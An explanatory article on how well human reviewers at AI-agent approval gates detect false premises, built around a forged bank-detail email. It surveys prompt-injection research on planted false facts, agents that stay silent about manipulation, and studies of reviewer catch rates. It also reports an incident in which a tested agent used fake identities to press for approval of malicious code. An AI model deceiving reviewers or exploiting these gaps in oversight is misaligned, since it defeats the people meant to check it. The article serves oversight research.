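# Can human reviewers detect false premises behind a well-argued AI proposal?

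## What an approval gate checks, and how a good argument can rest on a false input

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where an action cannot go ahead until a reviewer accepts it. Organisations put these gates in front of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading documents, querying databases and operating other software. The agent submits a proposal, meaning an action or decision together with the argument for it, and a person reads it and accepts or refuses it. Coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and a company can require the same approval for a payment, a refund or a change to someone's access rights.

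*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act treats human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk, and expects overseers to interpret a system's outputs and override them where necessary. Whether a reviewer can do that depends a good deal on the information they see when they decide, which is usually much less than the agent handled in reaching its proposal.

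### From the inputs to the proposal

Suppose a manufacturing company uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices, and an invoice for £180,000 comes in. The agent starts by gathering inputs. It opens the invoice, looks up the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's file, and searches the mailbox for recent correspondence. It compares these documents with one another and with the company's payment rules. Then it writes its proposal, which is to pay the £180,000 into the supplier's new bank account by Friday, and adds a rationale, the explanation of why this is the right thing to do. The rationale contains eight premises, that is, factual claims on which the conclusion depends:

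1. The supplier is on the company's approved list.
2. The budget holder signed a purchase order for £180,000.
3. The supplier delivered everything on the order.
4. The invoice matches the order.
5. The company has not yet paid the invoice.
6. Payment falls due on Friday.
7. Company policy is to pay an approved supplier's invoice by the due date, once the goods have arrived and the invoice matches a signed order, into the supplier's current account.
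8. The supplier's current account is a new one, with details in an email from its accounts department.

Seven of these are true, but the supplier did not send the email. Someone else wrote it and owns the new account, and the supplier has not changed banks.

The finance manager at the gate knows none of this. Here is roughly how the material shrinks on its way to her.

| Stage | What the system handled | What the reviewer sees |
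|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The whole email, the invoice, the order, the delivery note, the supplier's file | One line per document, such as "new account details received from supplier" |
| Tool use | Every query, its exact parameters and everything that came back | A log, often folded away and too long to read |
| Reasoning | Intermediate notes, comparisons, options tried and dropped | A few tidy paragraphs from the end of the process |
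| Action | A payment instruction with every field filled in | Payee, amount, account number, and a button to approve |

In principle, the reviewer could open the log. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that most agent interfaces offer a history of the tools used, but that its length and complexity make it prohibitively difficult for a person to inspect, so users tend to see only the final response. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's account of its own work can be misleading, because the reasoning it shows may differ from what drove the action, and its report may leave out a failure. The rationale is also generated text, so the reviewer should not treat it as a record of what happened.

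The agent's view was partial too, because it had read an email but had no contact with the supplier. The truth can therefore be lost between the world and the agent's inputs, or between those inputs and the reviewer's screen.

### Valid, but not sound

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true, and sound when it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The payment argument is valid, because if all eight premises were true, company policy would require the company to pay £180,000 into the new account by Friday. But it is not sound, because the premise about the new account is false.

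An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. For example, two companies might receive the same email saying that a supplier has changed banks. At the first company, the supplier really has changed banks and sent the email. At the second, a fraudster sent it from an address that looks right. Both companies' AI agents read identical text and produce identical proposals, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning has no basis for treating them differently. Approving both would lose the second company £180,000, while rejecting both would leave the first with an unpaid bill. Rechecking the logic won't help because it contains no mistake, and a more capable model would presumably write an even clearer argument from the same email.

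Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a similar argument about the agent's side of the gate. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the approval took place. An agent that cannot verify the approval cannot tell a true claim from a forged one, and a rule that rejects every such claim will also reject the true ones. They present this as an informal impossibility argument. It applies only when the agent lacks the evidence at the time it decides, and a phone call to the head of department would provide that evidence.

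The human reviewer is likewise better placed than the agent only if she has or obtains information the agent lacked. She can get it through an independent check, which tests a premise by a route that the source of the premise does not control. In the payment case, she might ring the supplier on a number from the original contract. Ringing the number at the foot of the email would be useless, because whoever wrote the email chose it.

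Careful reading can still expose a false premise. Two premises can contradict each other, a forged email can be clumsy, or the reviewer may happen to know that the supplier's finance director said last week that nothing was changing. But then she is using evidence about the facts, and she could follow the argument perfectly without doing that.

### How a premise becomes corrupted

A corrupted premise is one that is false because someone manipulated its source, the source went out of date, the agent misread the source, or the model made the claim up. The forged email is an example of source manipulation, the kind that security researchers have studied most, under the name of prompt injection.

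Prompt injection usually involves instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may take in, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. The forged email about the bank account needs no instructions because it supplies a false fact, and the agent reasons correctly from that fact to a wrong conclusion.

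Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a test that also covers false facts. They count planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle, whatever its wording. In one case, an agent resolving a dispute over a damaged item has been told by the user to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record shows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence, which the agent has to read, gives the authorised refund as $1,074.99. The researchers wrote 90 cases like this, set in simulated office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. They varied the form of the planted text while keeping the harmful result the same. In the refund case, the text could be a direct request for the larger amount, an invented policy or a false statement of fact.

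With no defence in place, five models carried out the harmful action in 17.0% of runs on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. All five are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the average may well be too high for those, but the difference between types of attack is probably more durable. Plain misstatements of the current situation succeeded in 18.6% of runs, against 15.0% for direct requests. When Zhang and colleagues added a filter that detects and removes suspicious text, direct requests fell to 2.4%, while misstatements, which look like ordinary data, fell only to 12.1%.

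Those agents also had an easier task than the one with the invoice. In every case, the user had named a record that settled the question, and the agent could access it. In the invoice case, the supplier is the proper authority on its own bank details, so a genuine notice of change overrides the old account number in the company's file. The agent therefore needs to know who wrote the email, and a rule about which sources have authority over which facts does not help much if the agent is wrong about the author.

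Other test designs give different success rates for planted instructions. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on long command-line tasks and found a mean success rate of 19.6%, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. In a public competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues, people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. Those rates count every failed attempt. Attackers could also see more of the agent's conversation than they normally would, so the organisers regard the rates as an upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt. However, a successful attack generally had to leave no trace in the agent's final response, which is the part a reviewer reads.

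Agents that notice something odd often do not mention it. In the command-line tests, explicit refusals made up at most 1.0% of runs for any model, and agents that escaped the attack mostly carried on with the task. In traces from two of the models, Zhang and colleagues found explicit remarks about manipulation in 43.4% of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 visibly resisted and 18.0% of those in which GLM-5 did. Each model visibly resisted in fewer than half of its runs, so these remarks appeared in roughly one run in five overall for Sonnet and one in twenty for GLM-5. Both models were least likely to remark on planted text that misstated the situation or the meaning of something they had seen. The absence of a warning in a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were clean.

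The remaining sources of false inputs don't require an attacker. A record goes stale when the facts change and nobody updates it. If the supplier really had moved banks, and the agent had taken the account number from a two-year-old file, the proposal would have been just as well argued, but the money would have gone to a closed account. A lapsed approval or last month's stock count can do similar damage.

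An agent can introduce a false input itself by misreading something as it works. Mitchell and colleagues describe "tool hallucination", in which an agent calls a tool that does not exist, calls a real one with the wrong parameters, or misreports what came back. For instance, an agent might look up the delivery note for a neighbouring order number and report that everything arrived. The output is plausible and hard to verify, and in a multi-step task the error carries into later steps. They cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that efforts to improve models' reasoning made this problem worse.

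A model can also invent a false input instead of misreading a source. This is known as "hallucination", and the fabricated content takes the same form as fact. For example, the rationale might include a claim that the supplier confirmed its new account by telephone when nobody made a call.

Each of these false premises appears in the proposal as a plain declarative sentence among seven others, but different checks would expose them. A reviewer who looks for the document behind a premise can catch a misreading, because the document and the premise differ, and an invention, because there is no document. Labels that show where each premise came from make this quicker. This check won't catch the forged email or the outdated file, because the agent has reported its source correctly. To catch those, she has to ask the supplier or whoever keeps the current record.

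### Scoring a reviewer

Judging whether a gate works takes two measures. The catch rate is the share of faulty proposals that reviewers refuse or correct, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that they wrongly refuse. Either number alone can mislead. A reviewer who refuses every payment has a perfect catch rate, but she also refuses all the good payments, so her refusals don't show which invoices were bad.

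Psychologists handle this with a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. They call it d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. So a reviewer who catches 84% of faulty proposals and wrongly refuses 16% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who catches 98% of faulty proposals but wrongly refuses 84% of sound ones has a d′ of only about 1, so she is worse at telling the two apart despite her higher catch rate.

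Whenever the two rates are equal, d′ is zero. This is true for a reviewer who refuses proposals at random, whether they refuse nine in ten or one in ten. The formula fails for a reviewer who refuses every proposal, because z(100%) is infinite. Analysts then adjust both rates to slightly below 100%, and d′ is again zero if there are equal numbers of faulty and sound cases.

Automation bias pushes reviewers towards the other extreme. It is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Mitchell and colleagues list it among the biases that hinder oversight, since it leads people to accept suggestions even when they are wrong. A reviewer who approves nearly everything raises very few false alarms but has a very low catch rate, and researchers have often measured low catch rates at real gates.

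However, a low catch rate does not by itself show automation bias. In the story of the two companies, the reviewer may be alert, sceptical and slow, but her d′ for that kind of fault is still zero because the honest and corrupted proposals have identical text. If her manager tells her to be stricter, she will reject more proposals of both kinds. If she rings the supplier to check, she can start to tell them apart, and her d′ rises above zero.

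## How often reviewers catch planted faults

Few organisations know what share of faulty proposals their reviewers catch. Refusals of faulty proposals go on record, but a mistaken approval looks like any other until something goes wrong, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Researchers therefore give reviewers proposals with known faults and count how many they catch. Two experiments from 2026 did this with AI coding agents. A much older series used scientific manuscripts, which resemble a well-argued proposal more closely than code does.

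### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it shows the user each command or file change and waits for approval before going ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these permission prompts with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

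Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The catch rate also depended on how many prompts the tester had already answered. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic called this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

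Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people who met it early or late, rather than tracking the same people through a session. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester would see the command, or how many testers were in each group.

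It also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate their d′, the measure of how well a reviewer tells faulty proposals from sound ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate throughout, their d′ would be roughly 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 late in it, meaning they had almost lost the ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones. But if they refused only 1% of harmless commands late in the session, their d′ at that point would be roughly 0.7, and most of the fall in the catch rate would reflect a growing reluctance to refuse any command.

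The 3% comes from the company's usage data, in which users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 in every 100 commands were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate still suggests many users approve prompts by reflex. The planted command is better evidence of this reflex, because the experimenters knew the right answer.

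Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Plans come up less often and determine what the agent will do for the next hour or so, so it makes sense that people read them. However, a user can reject a plan that contains no mistakes because she would rather do the job another way. The 39% is therefore good evidence that users are willing to refuse a plan, but not that they would notice a false statement in one.

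Many users have also turned off permission prompts, at least in part. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing, since Python can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. The catch rate is zero where there is no prompt, so a rate measured at the prompt overstates the protection users get in practice.

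Serious mistakes evidently pass through manual approval outside the laboratory too. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe action that the user had not explicitly asked for, about as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This is not a catch rate, because it leaves out the harmful actions that users refused, and flagged sessions are not typical.

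The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at stake. That probably made them less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The company does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also had a product to promote. It published the results in its announcement that Claude Code would replace manual approval with the automated check by default, and a low human catch rate helps to justify that decision.

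The 13.6% figure remains plausible for a stream of frequent, mostly harmless prompts, but it would be a poor estimate for a finance manager who approves three large payments a week and is accountable for each one.

### Code that passed its checks

A permission prompt contains very little to review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave participants more material and more time. It asked 36 people with at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task came with a written brief listing the requirements and automated checks that the code had to pass before the participant could submit it.

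The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In another two, the code contained a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements or failed in an unusual case. Participants were warned at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

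One task was to write a function that added up a member's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this fault. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance would equal the charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each attempt got.

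| Step reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, one after a general check and one by reading the code, which makes 28.

Participants relied on the required checks alone in only six attempts, so laziness does not explain these results very well. The most common failure, in 23 attempts, was doing extra checks that were unlikely to find any particular problem, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, participants investigated a reasonable worry, but it was the wrong one. In another five, they had the proof on the screen and didn't see what it meant.

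In another four attempts, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Recognising the defect would be enough at an approval gate, because the reviewer can refuse the proposal and leave the repair to someone else. If recognition alone counts as a catch, participants caught 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%.

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had not, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Asking reviewers at a gate how sure they are would therefore give very little information about whether they were right.

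Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, though mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they caught the defect. But participants who generally rated themselves higher were not necessarily more thorough than those who rated themselves lower.

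Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing in successful attempts, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones. This is a better hint that extra review helps, since it would fit with people stopping to read and think. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones.

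Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents for fixing silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The particular defect mattered even more. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, a spread the researchers had not expected from their pilot. The 39% average depends on the few defects they chose, and a different set could easily have produced 20% or 60%.

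#### What a warning did

The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw their first-round results before starting the second. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their rate of extra checking barely changed, from about 92% to 91%, but they recognised the defects more often. One participant explained that failing a task they had felt good about suggested the questions might contain a trap. Practice may also have helped. Working reviewers rarely get such feedback, because the faults they miss tend to stay hidden, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to their performance.

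Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether or not they had already met a blatant one. But when Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at the order of the tasks, they found that participants fixed 50% of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and only 9% when one task with correct code came in between.

If this is right, a single good result is enough to make a reviewer less vigilant again. But the 50% is 12 out of 24 attempts, and the 9% is one out of 11, from just six people. One more success would have doubled the 9%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers call it suggestive. The finding needs to be tested in a larger experiment before anyone designs a gate around it.

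The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low. Still, professionals seem to rely on passing tests in a similar way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the large technology company where the researchers worked. One shortcut they describe is treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. They conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is understandable when an agent can write code faster than anyone can read it.

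### Errors planted in scientific manuscripts

Medical journal editors worried about their reviewers long before AI agents existed. A journal sends each manuscript to outside experts, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Like a proposal, the manuscript argues from evidence to a conclusion, and the reviewer normally sees only what the authors chose to include.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 people who reviewed it missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. In that respect the argument was invalid, and a reader could have found this by comparing one part of the manuscript with another.

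In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They took a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, had already accepted and added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation. Reviewers found two of the eight on average. The experiment tested whether reviewers would do better if they did not know who wrote the paper, or if they had to sign their reports, but neither change helped.

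The largest of these experiments also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They sent the reviewers three test papers in turn, one before the training and two after it. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, later analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had found.

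On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, or 30% and 33%. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on academic publishing that discusses the experiment, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Luck alone therefore does not explain the differences between reviewers, and some were probably a good deal better at finding errors than others.

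Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial allocates patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it in each paper, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Noticing the flaw may have led reviewers to recommend rejection, or those who recommended rejection may have read the paper more carefully. Schroter and colleagues advise editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those concerning a study's context.

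For someone designing an approval gate, the share of errors found is more informative than the share of papers rejected, because a manuscript with nine or ten major errors gives a reviewer nine or ten reasons to reject it. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, only 15 reviewers recommended acceptance, even though the average reviewer missed most of the errors. The payment proposal has one false premise among eight, so a reviewer who misses it has no other false premise to catch.

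Training made a small difference. In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the research by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The difference is about half an error (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.9), and Cochrane rates the evidence for it as low-certainty because it comes from one trial of 418 reviewers. The benefit was no longer apparent when the researchers tested the reviewers again six months later, according to a summary published by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing.

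According to the same summary, training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. All the test papers were faulty, so the experiment could not measure whether training also made them reject more sound papers. The reviewers may have partly learned to be harsher, but they also found slightly more errors, which suggests that they learned something more useful as well, at least for a while.

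### Visible faults and corrupted premises

These catch rates, roughly 14% to 45%, are worryingly low. But the faults differ from the forged email in the payment example, because in nearly every case the reviewer already had the evidence or could produce it from the material she had.

| Fault | What would expose it | Did the reviewer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | The text of the command | Yes, in the prompt |
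| Silent defect in code | Comparing the code with the brief, or running the right test | Yes, both were open to her and she could run tests |
| Error of method in a manuscript | The account of the methods and results | Mostly, in the manuscript |
| Forged email about a bank account | An answer from the real supplier | No |

The dangerous commands also differ from a corrupted premise in that the testers judged a bare command, with no argument built on a false fact. The silent defects are a little more like one, because the passing checks looked like evidence that the code was right. But the checks had in fact passed, and the mistake was to conclude that the code met every requirement, when the researchers had said in advance that the checks did not cover everything. A careful reviewer could find that gap in the reasoning without doubting any of the facts she had been given.

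Most of the errors planted in manuscripts were flaws in a study's methods or interpretation, which reviewers could find by reading the manuscript. Invented data would be the scientific equivalent of the forged email. Suppose a researcher makes up 200 patients, describes a properly randomised trial and analyses the imaginary results correctly. An expert in trial design could find nothing to object to in the manuscript and would need the hospital's records to discover that the patients didn't exist.

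The measured rates are roughly an upper limit for a reviewer who only reads the proposal, since people who miss faults in the text are likely to miss false premises that the text doesn't reveal. If her habits are like those of Claude Code's users, she will refuse the fraudulent payment around 3% of the time. But a reviewer who calls the supplier about every change of bank details could do far better than anyone in these experiments, even if she is tired, overconfident and poor at spotting gaps in an argument.

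The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a real incident in July 2026 in which a human maintainer of an open-source project refused a malicious change submitted by an agent the institute was testing, although the agent had used fake identities to press for approval. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student had already warned the maintainer about the code. The student began to doubt his own judgement when two of the agent's accounts argued with him, but then confirmed his suspicion by running the code in an isolated environment, where he could see what it did without relying on the accounts' claims. One refusal is not enough to estimate a catch rate, and the institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

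A limited search found no experiment that falsified information an AI system's proposal relied on, left the argument intact and counted how many human reviewers noticed. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the empirical research on human oversight of AI as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, in which people look for mistakes in outputs. Security researchers such as Zhang and colleagues have measured how AI agents respond to planted misstatements, but without human reviewers.

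## What a persuasive explanation does to a reviewer's verdict

Experiments on AI explanations are closer to the payment case because they test whether people accept a wrong answer when it comes with a well-written argument. Most use quiz questions or news headlines, and the participants are members of the public with little at stake. But the material, like a proposal, gives a conclusion and a rationale, and researchers can remove or change the rationale to measure its effect.

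A rationale can make a reviewer more willing to accept proposals in general, or it can help her tell faulty proposals from sound ones. Suppose she sees 100 sound proposals and 100 faulty ones under each of three conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Sound proposals accepted | Faulty proposals accepted | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 69 | 31 | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
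| Persuasive rationale | 93 | 69 | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Informative rationale | 84 | 16 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |

The persuasive rationale lowers the reviewer's standard for saying yes, so her acceptances rise from 100 to 162 and more than twice as many faulty proposals get through. Her d′ stays at 1.0, which means she is no better at telling sound proposals from faulty ones. With the informative rationale, she accepts 100 proposals, the same number as with no rationale, but far more of them are sound.

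If only 10 proposals in every 1,000 are faulty, the persuasive rationale prevents about 238 needless refusals and lets through about four more faulty proposals. This trade-off is worthwhile unless one faulty approval does more harm than about 60 needless refusals. If each needless refusal costs the company £50 in staff time, 60 of them cost £3,000, far less than the £180,000 that the forged email costs. The company could also get the same trade-off without any rationale by telling the reviewer to be more lenient.

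### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Only some of the answers came with an explanation, a paragraph that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The questions were deliberately hard, and fewer than half of the participants in a pilot had answered any given question correctly.

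| Theta's answer | Agreed, no explanation | Agreed, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |

These figures exclude answers that came with links to sources; the links lowered agreement with wrong answers. The explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It raised agreement with right answers more, but Kim and colleagues do not list that difference among their significant results. If disagreeing with an answer counts as rejecting it, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, went from about −0.3 to −0.2. A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, as one would expect with questions chosen because the wrong answer sounds plausible. The explanations might have helped more on easier questions.

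Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations for right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations for wrong answers 5.51. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 27.6% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to put to Theta, compared with 65.3% when it came without one. A finance manager who has no follow-up questions may not make the phone call that would expose a fraud.

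Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured more directly how well people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people exam and trivia questions with a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They scored the replies by AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

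Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations averaged between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Under the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 and about 1, respectively. The internal probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers through the explanations.

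A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in the answer with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference. These results are close to the persuasive row of the invented table.

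The model's stated certainty helped people more than its reasons did. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong. At a gate, such wording might draw a reviewer's attention to a claim the model had partly made up. It would probably not help with the forged email, because the email states the new account number clearly and an agent that has read it correctly may have no reason to express doubt.

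The language models in both experiments are now old, but the limited evidence from 2026 does not suggest that newer ones write more informative explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that one-sided explanations raised acceptance of a reasoning model's answers whether or not they were correct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Across several leading models, the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model had argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model had argued against. However, the arguments against produced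 more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false case, though a payment that a reviewer has already approved is harder to undo.

### When the logic is good and a premise is false

Readers seem to mark down some bad arguments. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 people and 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Participants rated how true each headline was, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only a label calling the headline true or false, while another also saw reasons written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Some of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

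A wrong label without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so about 70% of the total shift came from the label alone.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned that comparison, and the limits of the rating scale may explain the result. Someone who gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point but can lower it by three.

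The researchers then compared valid explanations, which would prove a headline if they were true, with invalid ones, which would not. For the false headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, "Because vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than anything else" is a valid explanation, and "Because vaccine factories use a lot of electricity" is an invalid one.

When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was logically invalid than if it was valid. Explanations had raised belief by about the same amount, so bad logic may have cancelled their effect. When the AI called a true headline false, the difference between valid and invalid explanations was not significant (p = 0.13). The comparison rests on explanations for only 28 headlines, and the valid and invalid explanations may have differed in other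 ways.

Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn to spot invalid arguments. That would help reviewers reject invalid arguments, but the argument for the payment proposal is valid. Since a sound argument can't have a false conclusion, every valid explanation for a wrong verdict in this experiment must have contained a false premise. These explanations are therefore the closest match in the literature to the finance manager's problem. On false headlines, they were also more convincing than invalid explanations. A reviewer trained only in logic would approve of them, and might trust them more because they passed her test.

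The experiment by Kim and colleagues had a similar result. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradicting explanations 69.7% of the time. They agreed with the consistent wrong ones 83.3% of the time, at least as often as they agreed with explained right answers (about 79%). This comparison is also uncertain, because three questions are very few and those three may simply have been easier to doubt.

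About seven in ten people accepted an explanation that contradicted itself. They had little reason to try hard, and a reviewer with £180,000 at stake would presumably do better. But contradictions are the easy case, because everything she needs to spot them is on the page.

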